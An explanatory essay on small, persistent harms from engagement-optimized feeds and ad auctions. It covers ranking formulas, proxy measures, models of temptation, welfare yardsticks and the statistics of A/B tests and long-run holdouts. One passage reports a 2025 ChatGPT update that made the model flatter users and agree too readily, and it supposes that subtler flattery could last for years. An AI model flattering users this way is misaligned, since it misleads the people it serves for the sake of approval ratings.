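# Small, persistent harms from engagement-tuned feeds and ads: how to detect, measure and weigh them

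## What the harm is and which systems can cause it

Recommender systems are programs that choose and order the few items a person sees from a very large number. They fill the feeds of Facebook, TikTok, YouTube and X, and similar software chooses the advertisements in between. Companies tune these systems largely to engagement, meaning recorded behavior such as clicks, likes, replies and time spent. A service can raise engagement for years and still leave many users slightly worse off than another workable version of it would. This harm is hard to detect because it is very small on any one day.

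A woman opens a feed at nine in the evening to see whether her sister has posted photographs from a trip. She finds two, then scrolls through a video of a man restoring a vise, some arguments and some advertisements until she puts the phone down at ten. No post broke a rule, and nobody cheated or threatened her, so she has nothing to file a complaint about. But if a friend asked her the next morning, she would say she had meant to look at the photographs and then call her sister. The hour wasn't bad, but she would have preferred to spend it differently, and the same thing will probably happen the next evening.

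### How a feed picks its posts

Most large feeds work in roughly the same way. When the woman opens the app, the software gathers candidate posts. X gathers about 1,700, according to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026), which traced the company's published code from the finished timeline back to its sources. Facebook starts with everything her friends, groups and followed pages have posted, and a lightweight model cuts this to about 500 posts, according to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*. A heavier model then estimates how likely she is to like, reply to or repost each remaining post, among other actions. It bases these estimates mainly on how people like her reacted to similar posts, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*.

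The software next turns these predictions into a single score by multiplying each probability *p* by a fixed weight *w* and adding up the results:

*S* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*p*ₖ

*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) reports that the weights X, then called Twitter, published in 2023 included 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. If the model gives the parking argument a 3% chance of a reply from her, a 1% chance of a repost and a 5% chance of a like, the argument scores 0.405 + 0.010 + 0.025 = 0.440. Her sister's photograph has a 30% chance of a like but only a 1% chance each of a reply and a repost, so it scores 0.295. The feed puts the argument first, although she is six times as likely to like the photograph. In August 2026 X published a reply weight of 5.0. With the other two weights and the forecasts unchanged, the argument would score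 0.185 and the photograph 0.210, so the photograph would come first. How much a reply should count is a value judgment by the company that data alone can't settle.

Real ranking formulas are longer, often with hundreds of extra terms, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which reports on a workshop of academics and staff from seven large platforms. Predicted negative reactions, such as a tap on "not interested," lower a post's score. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* points out that these reactions carried a high weight in the 2023 code. After scoring, the software typically spaces out posts by the same author and inserts ads. Outsiders can see only part of these systems. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where X's running code depends on a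 model, list or setting that the company left out of the release.

A company may care about revenue, or about whether a user will still be glad of the service next year, but it has no good way to trace either back to a single choice of post. A click arrives within seconds, and every post yields either a reaction or the lack of one. Companies therefore use engagement as a proxy measure, a quantity they optimize because it is easy to record and stands in for what people care about. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) defines engagement as behavior in the normal course of use that designers *think* correlates with value to somebody. The correlation is real but loose. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) notes that people reply to posts that anger them and watch videos out of temptation. Researchers have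 also built formal models of why engagement and benefit diverge.

Until 2012, YouTube ranked videos by how often people clicked on them. The ranking worked as designed, but it spread sexualized or misleading thumbnails, because a thumbnail is all a person sees before clicking. Cunningham and colleagues report that when YouTube moved to a measure that included watch time, clicks fell at first, but more users kept coming back in the long run. Watch time is a better proxy than clicks for what users value, but it is still imperfect.

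### How an advertisement gets its place

Each time an advertising slot comes up, the platform runs an instant auction. Each advertiser has set a goal, such as the installation of an app, and a price it will pay for each one. The auction combines that bid with the probability that this user will do what the advertiser wants, according to Meta's *Bidding overview*. In the simplest case, it multiplies the two. A $10 bid with a 1 in 1,000 chance of an installation is worth one cent per showing; a $4 bid with a 1 in 200 chance is worth two cents, and wins. Meta also counts the ad's quality and relevance, according to The Keyword's *Meta uses automated auctions to deliver ads on Facebook and Instagram*, so users' irritation can affect the result to the extent that the quality score reflects it.

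Free websites often show advertisements with close-ups of earwax or toenail fungus. The Knight Institute's essay on recommendation algorithms attributes these to the optimization of click rates rather than to malice. Hardly anyone clicks on any advertisement, so if one person in a thousand clicks on the fungus out of morbid curiosity, the ad counts as a success. A tally of clicks doesn't distinguish the other 999, who flinch and scroll on, from people who felt nothing.

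### How a company chooses between versions

Engineers constantly propose changes to these systems, and companies usually test these changes with a randomized comparison, or A/B test. The company randomly assigns some users to the new version and others to the old one. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the two groups' averages that is too large to be explained by chance must come from the change. Cunningham and colleagues write that launch tests typically run for one or two weeks on measures such as clicks, posts viewed and content quality, and that companies may also judge teams on results over six to twelve months, compared with a group that never received the new features.

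The same paper describes an experiment in which Facebook gave some users a feed closer to chronological order. Time spent was down 3% after ten days and still falling when the test ended. Judged by time spent alone, that feed did worse. But time spent also falls when a woman sees her sister's photographs and stops scrolling to make a phone call, and her shorter visit is counted the same way as that of someone who left out of boredom.

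Chatbot makers train their models partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and choose between versions with the same kind of test used for feeds. Feeds and language models are also merging. X's 2025 code uses Grok, the company's language model, for moderation, annotation and ranking, and Mark Zuckerberg told investors that Meta was working on combining language models with its feeds and ad system.

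### Four conditions

Low-grade misoptimization is a lasting shortfall in what a system does for people, trivial in each instance, that arises because the system succeeds on its measure and not because it breaks. A case has to meet four conditions:

1. The loss is small in each instance.
2. It persists, day after day, for as long as people use the system.
3. It comes from success on a proxy measure.
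4. A feasible alternative would avoid it.

Public databases of AI incidents define an incident as a single event, so small losses that build up over time rarely appear in them. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) acknowledges this limitation in its own sources. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, gives the same warning about dependency and subtle persuasion. A lack of recorded incidents is therefore weak evidence that a feed is harmless, though it isn't evidence of harm either.

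The condition about the proxy separates this harm from an ordinary malfunction, which better engineering fixes. When the measure no longer tracks the benefit it stands for, engineering the system to score higher on that measure can widen the gap between them.

The harm is the difference between the hour the woman had and the hour that a feasible version of the feed would have given her, so she can be harmed without ending the evening worse off than she began it. Somebody has to specify that version, and the obvious candidates can have drawbacks. Users whom Twitter kept on a chronological feed saw about 8% more "marginally abusive" posts per day than other users, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* explores ranking by what users say they want to see, and finds that it reduces angry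 and partisan content but may strengthen echo chambers.

This kind of harm has no settled name. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, use "accumulative AI risk" for any harm that builds up through repeated use, including harm that becomes severe. Others describe the problem as one of value alignment or misalignment. *What are you optimizing for?* (2021) applies these terms to recommenders, as does Vendrov and Nixon's *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, which estimates the loss at a million years of healthy life annually but acknowledges that the figure is speculative. "Misalignment" is too broad here because it also covers rare disasters. "Diffuse harm" describes how the loss is spread but not where it comes from. "Self-control costs" covers scrolling for longer than intended but not seeing a badly matched advertisement.

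### Hard cases

An annoying advertisement that funds a free service usually falls outside the definition. If the only realistic alternatives are a subscription that most users would refuse or no service at all, users put up with the annoyance in exchange for the service, and that exchange may be fair. The advertisement does meet the definition when a different one, or slightly fewer of them, would have brought in nearly the same money with less irritation. The fungus close-up probably meets it, because the platform could have filled the slot with something else.

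A dull feed more often results from a weak recommendation system than from one with the wrong goal. According to the Knight Institute's essay, users engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts on most platforms, and only a little over 5% even on TikTok. Much of the tedium arises because people are hard to predict. Dullness counts as a harm here only when the system shows a tedious post because it scores well, as when a video delays its point to gain watch time, and a better choice was available.

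Suppose instead that a feed steers one user with an eating disorder toward dieting videos until she needs hospital treatment. This harm is far worse than anything in the woman's evening, so it is not low-grade, even though the same ranking formula may have caused both. It also calls for different methods, because her case would barely change an average over millions of users, while a doctor or a court can establish what happened to her. Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, similarly distinguish tangible harm, such as a broken arm, which a third party can verify afterward, from intangible harm, which people usually can't observe directly.

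A fault that a company fixes within a day does not meet the persistence condition, however serious it is. The nearest real example took three days to fix. The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* describes how OpenAI released an update in 2025 that made ChatGPT flatter users and agree with them too readily, then withdrew it. Training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened earlier safeguards against this behavior. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but users in the A/B tests liked it, and OpenAI relied on the tests. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* calls that the wrong decision. The episode was short because the flattery was obvious. Flattery too subtle for anyone to post screenshots of could have met all four conditions and lasted for years.

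Some users are content with a feed that others regret using. Their contentment counts, and other people's regret does not mean the feed harms these users, but the system may still be harming others. Li, Jiang and Liu cite research on adolescents in which social media use was linked to better momentary well-being for some, worse for others, and had little or no link for the rest. OpenAI made a related point in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that one default cannot suit 500 million weekly users. The workable test is whether an alternative would serve most users better without taking much from those already well served. A setting that lets people choose may do that more easily than a new default for everyone.

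### How small is small

Studies of such losses measure outcomes like happiness, regret and loneliness, each on its own scale. To compare the results, researchers often convert them into standard deviations (SD), which describe how much people typically differ from the average. Among adult men, the SD of height is about 7 centimeters, so if every man in a city grew by 7 millimeters, the effect would be 0.1 SD. A man of average height after the change would be taller than about 54% of men before it, instead of 50%. No one would notice the change in a neighbor, but comparing large random samples from before and after would show it clearly.

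Effects on feeds can be about this size. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment in which people rated posts from their own Twitter timelines. Their desire to see more posts of the same kind was 0.18 SD lower for political posts than for others, which is equivalent to a height difference of 1.3 centimeters.

The same average loss of 0.1 SD may mean that everybody lost a little, or that one person in ten lost a full SD (equivalent to 7 centimeters in height) while the other nine lost nothing. Only the first case is low-grade misoptimization.

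## Choosing a yardstick other than engagement

A company that ranks posts by predicted engagement and then tests the ranking by measuring engagement learns only whether the ranking works as designed. To learn whether users benefit, it needs a measure of benefit that the system does not optimize.

Take the woman who opened her feed to find her sister's photographs, and suppose she has 40 free minutes. Anything else she might do with them is worth 2 points a minute to her. Feed A holds her for 20 minutes worth 3 points each. Feed B holds her for all 40, of which 15 are worth 3 points each and 25 are worth only 1. Engagement favors B by two to one, but subtracting the value of her other options reverses the result:

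Feed A: 20 × (3 − 2) = +20

Feed B: 15 × (3 − 2) + 25 × (1 − 2) = −10

B's session is worth 70 points and A's is worth 60, and even B's dull stretch has some value. B is still worse overall because its extra 20 minutes took the place of something better.

### Why a person stays too long

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) explains how people can sit through those 25 minutes even when doing so isn't best for them. It compares a feed to a bowl of potato chips at a party. A host who sees that the bowl is empty may refill it, although some of the guests were hoping he would take it away.

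Their model splits the user into two selves. An impulsive self reacts to each item, and if the item appeals to it, she moves straight on to the next one. Only when an item fails to appeal does a reflective self get to decide whether to leave. The reflective self bears the result, so the model counts its benefit as hers. It also decides whether to open the app at all, knowing how sessions usually go. Four quantities determine what happens:

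- *v*, the value of an average item while the reflective self is still interested
- *q*, the span: the chance, after each item, that the reflective self wants more
- *p*, the "moreishness": the chance that an item carries the impulsive self on to the next
- *W*, the value of whatever she would otherwise do in the time one item takes

The reflective self stays interested for 1/(1 − *q*) items on average and gains *v* − *W* from each. After that the impulsive self carries on for another *p*/(1 − *p*) items, which bring no benefit and cost *W* each. The expected length of a session, *T*, and its expected net benefit, *S*, are therefore:

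*T* = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

*S* = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

If *S* would be negative, she doesn't open the app. With *v* = 3, *W* = 2 and *q* = 0.9, making the posts more moreish has these effects:

| Moreishness *p* | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | +10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | +8 |
| 0.8 | 14 | +2 |
| 0.833 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

Sessions lengthen steadily until she abruptly quits, and the longest ones leave her with no net benefit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this holds whenever only moreishness varies. But session length alone can't show whether a long session benefited her. If the company leaves *p* at zero and raises the span to 0.933, she again views 15 items, and her net benefit is +15.

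In practice, posts combine these qualities. When more moreish posts are also more enjoyable, benefit can rise with engagement for a while before it falls. The paper shows that if the most engaging content is not the most beneficial, it must either be more moreish or have a longer span and less value per item, like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done.

Engagement is a good guide when no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value. If *p* never exceeds α, and every average value is within β of some *v*₀, then the user's loss from maximizing engagement is at most 2β*T*\* + α(*v*₀ + β)/(1 − α), where *T*\* is the session length under the best content. This loss approaches zero as α and β do.

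These are proofs about an idealized user, not measurements of real feeds. The company in the model wants only to make her happy, but the problem still arises because the company sees what she does and not how much she benefits. Her reflective self correctly predicts what the average session will be worth to her, so she never does worse than she would by staying away. To end up with Feed B's −10, she would also have to make a mistake, such as opening the app believing she would stop after the 15 good minutes. Low-grade misoptimization doesn't require that mistake, since a user who correctly expects +2 will come back every day even though another version of the feed would have given her +10.

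### Temptation, and the trouble with steering

*Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) shows why ranking posts by how much they enrich people, rather than by engagement, can fail. In its model, every item has an enrichment *u*, which is what the user really wants from it, and a temptation *t*, which is its immediate pull. The user picks the item with the highest λ*u* + (1 − λ)*t*, where λ is the weight she gives to enrichment when choosing.

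Let λ be 0.3. A documentary with *u* = 8 and *t* = 2 scores 3.8, a gossip clip with *u* = 3 and *t* = 9 scores 7.2, and a game already on her phone, with *u* = 2 and *t* = 6, scores 4.8. If the platform recommends only the documentary, she plays the game because it scores higher, and gets 2 points of enrichment (*u*). If it recommends the clip, she watches it and gets 3. One of the three researchers kept a DVD of *Lawrence of Arabia* for four months, returned it unwatched, and later saw the film on a 15-hour flight. For a student avoiding exam preparation, the best recommendation may be none at all.

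The model also assumes that people give enrichment more weight when they rate an item than when they choose it. With a weight of 0.7 on enrichment, the documentary beats the clip by 6.2 to 4.8, but with a weight of 0.5, the clip still wins by 6 to 5. If so, ratings are better evidence than choices but share some of their bias. Anwar and colleagues say their results suit YouTube or Netflix, where people choose what to watch, better than feeds such as X, where seeing a post and consuming it are nearly the same.

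Could the user retrain the feed herself by ignoring tempting posts? Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out how far ahead she would have to look. Here the reflective self decides whether to engage with an item, and the impulsive self determines for how long. Skipping a tempting item costs her a small reward now and teaches the system something about her for later. When other users' habits dominate the system's guess about what she wants, skipping pays only if the number of future interactions she takes into account exceeds

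*r*(*b*) / (*r*(*b*) − *r*(*a*))

where *r*(*a*) is her reward from the tempting item and *r*(*b*) her reward from the better one. If the rewards are 5 and 10, she must look more than 2 interactions ahead. If they are 9.5 and 10, she must look more than 20 ahead. The smaller the loss on each item, the less reason she has to correct it, which helps explain how low-grade losses could persist among sensible people.

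A button for showing disinterest makes this easier. If the tempting item holds her attention twice as long as the better one, and pressing the button carries a penalty of 0.25, the threshold falls from 20 interactions to 11. Shirali assumes that users know their own rewards and that the system knows their strategies, so real users may face a heavier burden than in this example.

### Six yardsticks

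Even in the invented example, where every value is known, the verdict depends on what one measures:

| Measure | Feed A | Feed B | Favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent | 20 | 40 | B |
| Total value of the session | 60 | 70 | B |
| Average value per minute | 3 | 1.75 | A |
| Minutes worth less than the alternative | 0 | 25 | A |
| Net benefit | +20 | −10 | A |

Nobody can observe the last row directly. Researchers use six main substitutes for it, and each can be wrong in its own way.

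Item ratings are users' answers to a question about a single post, such as whether it was worth their time. They can directly inform ranking, and a company can collect them for a random sample of posts, including those people skipped. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that viewers confirmed only 48.3% of the matches that earlier rules had inferred between videos and interests. A model trained on the viewers' answers raised that figure to 63.2%. When Meta added the model's predictions to the ranking in a test on more than 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4% and low ratings fell by 6.84%.

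That probably improved the feed, but the system now optimizes partly for predicted answers, so good ratings are no longer independent evidence that it serves people well. An outside evaluator would do better to ask a different question and keep the answers out of the ranking. The evaluator should also use real answers rather than predicted ones. At a workshop described by Cunningham and colleagues, one platform reported that its predictions typically correlated with actual answers at only about 0.2, where 1 is perfect agreement.

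The wording of a survey question also affects the answers. Participants in the same workshop found that "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" often drew quite different answers, and that it was hard to get people to choose anything below 4 on a five-point scale. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared three questions across 18 countries, with about 59,000 to 76,000 answers to each: whether a video was worth the viewer's time, whether it matched her interests, and whether she was likely to return for more like it. Answers about returning correlated with the other two at only about 0.6. Bakhshi and colleagues favor the question about returning because it best predicts whether people use the platform the next day. That suits a company that wants people to come back, but it means the yardstick is chosen because it agrees with retention.

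Rating a single post also doesn't measure what the user gave up to see it. Asking about regret later can help, because people can compare the whole session with what they had meant to do. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people how long they want to spend on a service and comparing the answer with how long they do spend. In their model, the gap equals the *p*/(1 − *p*) unwanted items. Minimizing regret doesn't always maximize benefit, though, since someone who never opens the app has no regret about using it. People may also report regret because they think they ought to feel it. If users rate single posts well but regret the session, as they might with Feed B, the problem is probably that the feed is hard to leave, not that its posts are poor.

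Declared values come from asking people what they want a feed to promote. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a system that surveys users about their priorities and reorders their feeds to match, for example by raising posts that express humility and lowering those concerned with reputation. The system can only reorder posts that the platform's ranking has already selected. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young American adults built feeds for imagined people with given values, and the study concludes that ranking by stated preference is a promising complement to ranking by engagement. Declared values capture aims that clicks don't, but people may declare values they wish they had and then find the resulting feed dull.

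Mood and life satisfaction reflect everything a feed affects, including sleep and friendships, but many other things affect them too. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to ranking typically move such broad measures by less than 0.05 SD over one to six months. For height, 0.05 SD would be 3.5 millimeters. In one internal study, hiding the number of likes on Instagram reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% but had no effect on general well-being. Both results can be right, because sparing some people an unpleasant comparison is a benefit even if it is too small to show up in how they judge their lives. Mood and life satisfaction can also diverge, as when an hour of funny videos improves someone's mood tonight but makes them sleep worse tomorrow.

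Willingness to accept is the smallest payment for which a person would give up a service for a set time, such as $30 for a month. It combines all her reasons for using the service into one number, and if researchers actually pay her to stop, she has reason to answer carefully. But the price reflects habit and misjudgment as well as benefit. If she thinks of Feed B as 15 good minutes, she will value it at +15 an evening and demand payment to give it up, although it leaves her 10 worse off. Richer people also tend to ask more for the same loss. Someone whose friends all use a service may ask a high price to quit alone, yet prefer that everyone quit together.

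Retention, the rate at which people keep coming back, is still a measure of behavior, but deciding to open an app allows more reflection than continuing to scroll. Retention can also expose damage that shorter tests miss. Facebook removed some of its quality rules for a random group of users, and after a month their activity was up on most measures, with views of posts about 0.4% higher. After two years their activity was lower, according to sources that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Retention is much worse at detecting a lasting shortfall in benefit, because the user in the moreishness table above returns whether her net benefit is +10 or +2, and leaves only when it would turn negative.

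Retention can also conflict with what people say they want. Staff from several platforms told the workshop that users kept on chronological feeds for months or years came back substantially less. Yet Americans prefer chronological feeds to algorithmic ones by 46% to 26%, according to YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*. The heaviest users prefer algorithmic feeds by 44% to 38%, and in an earlier YouGov poll, adults under 30 did too, by 51% to 30%. Counting everyone's preference equally could therefore favor a different feed than weighting preferences by hours of use. The polls can't show whether heavy users scroll more because the algorithm suits them or have come to like what they are used to.

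### What choices do reveal

Continued reliance on behavior can be defended, although Anwar and colleagues note that some scholars call it "indefensible." A user who makes a choice gives up time she could have spent elsewhere, whereas she gives up nothing by answering a survey. She also knows things about her evening that no researcher does, and an evaluator who overrules her choices may be substituting his own taste. People will also use a feed more if it saves them the trouble of searching.

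*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) modeled the choices of two million American Netflix users among about 7,000 titles and checked the model against a randomized experiment. It estimates that engagement would fall by 4% if Netflix went back to matrix factorization, an older method that infers tastes from patterns in viewing, by 12% if everyone saw the most popular titles, and by 16% if recommendations were random. Recommended titles were watched more mainly because they reached people likely to want them. Showing a title to an average user explained only 6.8% of the difference in viewing.

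Many of these viewers may well have been better off. Zielnicki and colleagues write that higher retention should also reflect greater consumer welfare, but they decline to make precise claims about the value to users, because the effect on welfare depends on why people watch more. Viewing could rise 12% because people found films they love or because they found it harder to stop. Netflix users also pay for a subscription, so keeping the service is a more deliberate decision than opening a free feed.

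Some choices depend so heavily on the default setting that they reveal little about what benefits people. An internal Meta document from 2021, which Cunningham and colleagues quote, reports that only 0.72% of people hid their like counts when they had to turn the setting on, but 35% kept them hidden when that was the default. Because changing the default made the share almost 50 times as large, neither percentage measures how many people are better off without like counts.

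### Worse than what?

A yardstick gives a result only when an evaluator specifies what to compare the feed with. Suppose the woman could also choose a chronological feed, which she would use for 20 minutes at 2.5 points a minute. If her remaining time is worth 2 points a minute, her 40 minutes are worth 80 points with no service, 90 with the chronological feed, 100 with Feed A and 70 with Feed B. Feed B therefore leaves her 10, 20 or 30 points worse off, depending on the comparison.

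If a Feed C left her with 85, she would be 5 points better off than with no service and 15 points worse off than with Feed A. Its maker could truthfully report a benefit, and its critics a loss. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) applies both comparisons to software that suggests outings. One rule tests whether an outing is likely to beat staying at home, and the other tests whether it comes close to the best outing available. In the paper's simulation, ordinary recommendations left 43.8% of the simulated travelers better off than their own choices would have, and 39.7% worse off. Real travelers may differ, but the simulation shows how a system can harm many people even when it helps more.

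Each comparison suits a different decision. Someone thinking of deleting an app should compare it with no service, and a regulator who wants platforms to offer a chronological feed should compare the current feed with a chronological one. Low-grade misoptimization means a feed does worse than a feasible alternative, so the most direct test is to compare it with a better ranking that the company could run. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* compared Twitter's ranking with a chronological feed and also built a third feed from the tweets users said they valued.

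The labels "chronological" and "no service" both need defining. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the "chronological" feeds in company experiments usually keep some filters for quality and variety, and that the experiments measure effects on people who read posts, not on those who write them. "No service" could mean that one person leaves a network or that everyone does. Someone who leaves alone loses touch with friends who are still on it, but if they all left together, they might go back to phoning each other.

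## Why ordinary tests pass such a system, and how to repair them

A company can choose a sensible measure and a fair comparison and still release a feed that leaves people slightly worse off. Before release, engineers check how accurately the ranking predicts behavior, then test it on live users for a week or two. After release, staff count posts that break the rules, and outsiders collect reports of serious incidents. These checks catch broken software and large amounts of spam, but they can all miss a small, steady harm.

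### Accuracy on old data

The easiest check uses records of past behavior. Engineers hide some of the records, often a fifth, train the ranking model on the rest and measure how well it predicts the hidden part. A model does well on this check if it predicts that the woman looking for her sister's photographs will watch the vise video, whether or not she is glad she watched it. The records also mostly cover posts that the old model showed her, so they provide little evidence about how she would have used a different feed. A company that collects ratings of randomly chosen posts can also hide some of those ratings and check whether the new model favors the posts people rated highly.

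A score from a single moment also misses what happens once a system learns from its own choices. A feed shows popular videos, people click on them because they are there, and the clicks make the videos look even more popular. Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach (2026) studied such loops in *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*. They ran eight recommendation algorithms through repeated rounds on data about films, music and products. In each round, every simulated user received 30 recommendations, picked one at random and rated it, and the researchers then retrained the algorithm on the enlarged data. Some algorithms became less diverse and more biased toward popular items over the rounds. Two standard corrections could have a lasting effect if set to a suitable strength.

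A company can use such a simulation to find a feedback loop before it affects any user. But the simulated users choose at random and like nearly everything, with ratings that average 4 by design, so the method can't show whether real people benefit.

### How many people a test needs

Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users each run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 A/B tests on real people a year, according to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop with experts from 15 platforms. Most of these tests are large enough to detect a change in clicks, but a small change in well-being is harder to detect.

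Suppose a company puts *n* people in each of two groups and asks them all the same question about their well-being. Even if the two versions are identical, the averages will differ a little by chance. The typical size of that chance difference, called the standard error, is √(2/*n*) SD. By the usual 5% standard, analysts count a difference as real only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For 80% of tests to clear that bar, the true effect must be larger by another 0.84 standard errors, which makes 2.80 in all. Setting the effect *d* equal to 2.80 × √(2/*n*) and solving for *n* gives:

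*n* = 2 × 2.80² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*²

| True effect (SD) | People per group | People per group with a good baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,600 | 800 |
| 0.06 | 4,400 | 2,200 |
| 0.03 | 17,400 | 8,900 |
| 0.01 | 157,000 | 80,000 |

The last column assumes that the company also asked everyone the same question before the test. Some people are more cheerful than others whatever feed they use, and an earlier answer lets analysts remove much of that difference. If the two answers correlate at *r*, adjusting for the earlier one by regression cuts the required number by a fraction *r*². The table uses a correlation of 0.7, which cuts it by 49%. Subtracting each person's first answer from the second is riskier, because it helps only when the correlation is above 0.5. At 0.3, it raises the required number by 40%.

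Software records every user's clicks, but only some users answer surveys. In a test with 200,000 users in each group, of whom 5% answer a question about well-being, the smallest effects that the formula above says can be reliably detected are a 0.009 SD gain in engagement and a 0.04 SD loss of well-being. A change that slightly raises engagement but lowers users' well-being by three times as much, in SD, will therefore probably look like a pure gain.

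Companies have run into this problem. Cunningham and colleagues quote a Facebook document that calls the company's measures of user sentiment "too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions." They also describe a 2018 survey of 100,000 Facebook users that found no difference in general well-being between people who had received a major ranking change and a group that had gone without it for six months. If the groups were equal in size, the survey could reliably detect an effect of about 0.018 SD. It is therefore good evidence against a large average effect on that measure, but it could easily have missed an effect of 0.01 SD.

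Most tests are too small to detect such harms reliably. With 1,600 people in each group, a test would miss a true loss of 0.03 SD about 86% of the time, and a team that reads "no significant difference" as "no harm" will launch the change. The repair is to set the largest acceptable loss beforehand, say 0.02 SD, and to launch only if the 95% confidence interval excludes any larger loss. A test that is too small then delays the launch instead of allowing it. If the change has no effect, this rule requires about 39,000 people per group for an 80% chance of approval.

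### How small launches add up

Suppose a team launches 20 changes in a year, and each one lowers users' well-being by 0.01 SD. The team tests each change on 17,400 people per group, which gives it about a 15% chance of detecting the loss. If the effects add up, well-being has fallen by 0.2 SD by the end of the year, comparable to a 1.4-centimeter difference in height. The team could detect that loss by comparing the December version with the January version, using only about 400 people per group.

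If changes were as likely to help as to hurt, 20 effects of 0.01 SD would mostly cancel, leaving a typical total of about 0.045 SD in either direction. Small effects add up when something pushes them the same way, and a rule of launching whatever raises engagement can do that. Many participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe had found that posts with higher predicted engagement tended to be of lower quality, and said the relationship was often strong enough to cause serious problems in ranking.

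A company could guard against this with a cumulative budget, a limit on the total loss it will accept in a year, perhaps 0.1 SD. It would add up the estimated effects of all its launches, including estimates that are not statistically significant. In the example, the 20 estimates would sum to about −0.2 SD with a standard error of 0.048. That total is about four standard errors from zero, although only about three of the 20 tests would have shown a significant effect. Once the company had used up the budget, its next launch would have to make users better off.

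The running total would probably understate the harm, because a team that looks at well-being results before launching will tend to keep changes that did well by luck, and because two changes that are harmless alone can do harm together. So the company needs to measure the combined effect separately.

### What two weeks can miss

Short tests also capture only part of an effect that builds slowly, and a larger sample doesn't change that. According to Sigerson and colleagues, the effect of a social media ranking change on the number of daily users takes about a month to reach half its long-run size. If the effect keeps closing half of the remaining gap each month, a one-week test captures about 15% of it and a two-week test about 28%. Detecting an effect 28% as large takes roughly 13 times as many people.

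Effects that change direction are rarer. The platforms' experts largely agreed that short-run and long-run effects usually have the same sign, and Microsoft reported that it could not find one experiment in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction. But the experts named some exceptions, including changes to the quality or relevance of content, which is where low-grade misoptimization is most likely. When Facebook limited its notifications to relevant ones, people at first spent less time on the service, but after a year they were spending more than the comparison group. When YouTube pushed down videos it classed as "trashy," watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, then recovered and rose within three months. When Bing deliberately made its search results worse, people put more effort into refining their searches, which could look like engagement in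 a short test, and only gradually came back less often.

It is unclear how common such reversals are. Companies may publish them more readily because they make better stories, but few companies run tests long enough to find them.

The most direct repair is a long-run holdout, a random group of users whom the company keeps on an older version for months or years. It measures slow effects and the combined effect of many launches, so it can be used to check a cumulative budget. At least seven platforms have tested a single feature for three months or more, including Google in its long-run experiments on ads. Holdouts have drawbacks, because engineers must maintain two versions and some users go without real improvements. If the company has made 20 changes in the meantime, the result also doesn't show which of them did the damage.

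A holdout can also mislead. The older version may keep learning from the behavior of people on the new one, so the two feeds grow more alike. If unhappy users leave the new version, those who remain will look happier, so the company should survey everyone it originally assigned, including people who have quit. It also has to ask them whether they benefit from the feed. Cunningham and colleagues list posts viewed, daily users and content quality as the usual measures for holdout groups, and a loss too small to drive anyone away might not change any of these measures.

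### Predicting the long term from the short term

No company can wait a year for each of 10,000 tests, so many estimate long-term effects with a *surrogate index*, a method that the economists Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang developed. Analysts use data on past users to fit a formula that predicts the later outcome from early measurements. They then apply it to the early measurements of each person in a new test. The estimated long-term effect is the difference in average prediction between the test's two groups.

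*Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) sets out the two main assumptions. The change must affect the later outcome only through the early measurements, and the relationship between those measurements and the outcome must be the same in the new test as in the old data. Both assumptions can fail. A participant in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe gave the example of a company whose users tend to be active on day 60 if they were active on day 7. If the company starts sending everyone a notification every seven days, activity on day 7 will rise, but it will no longer predict activity on day 60 as it did before.

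The formula can also be wrong from the start. People with a lot of free time use a service more both this week and next year, so the formula may credit this week's use with an effect that comes from free time. As a result, short-term engagement can rise while long-term retention falls, which *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) calls the surrogate paradox. Sigerson and colleagues therefore prefer formulas based on past experiments to ones based on ordinary usage records, but few companies have run enough long experiments to build one.

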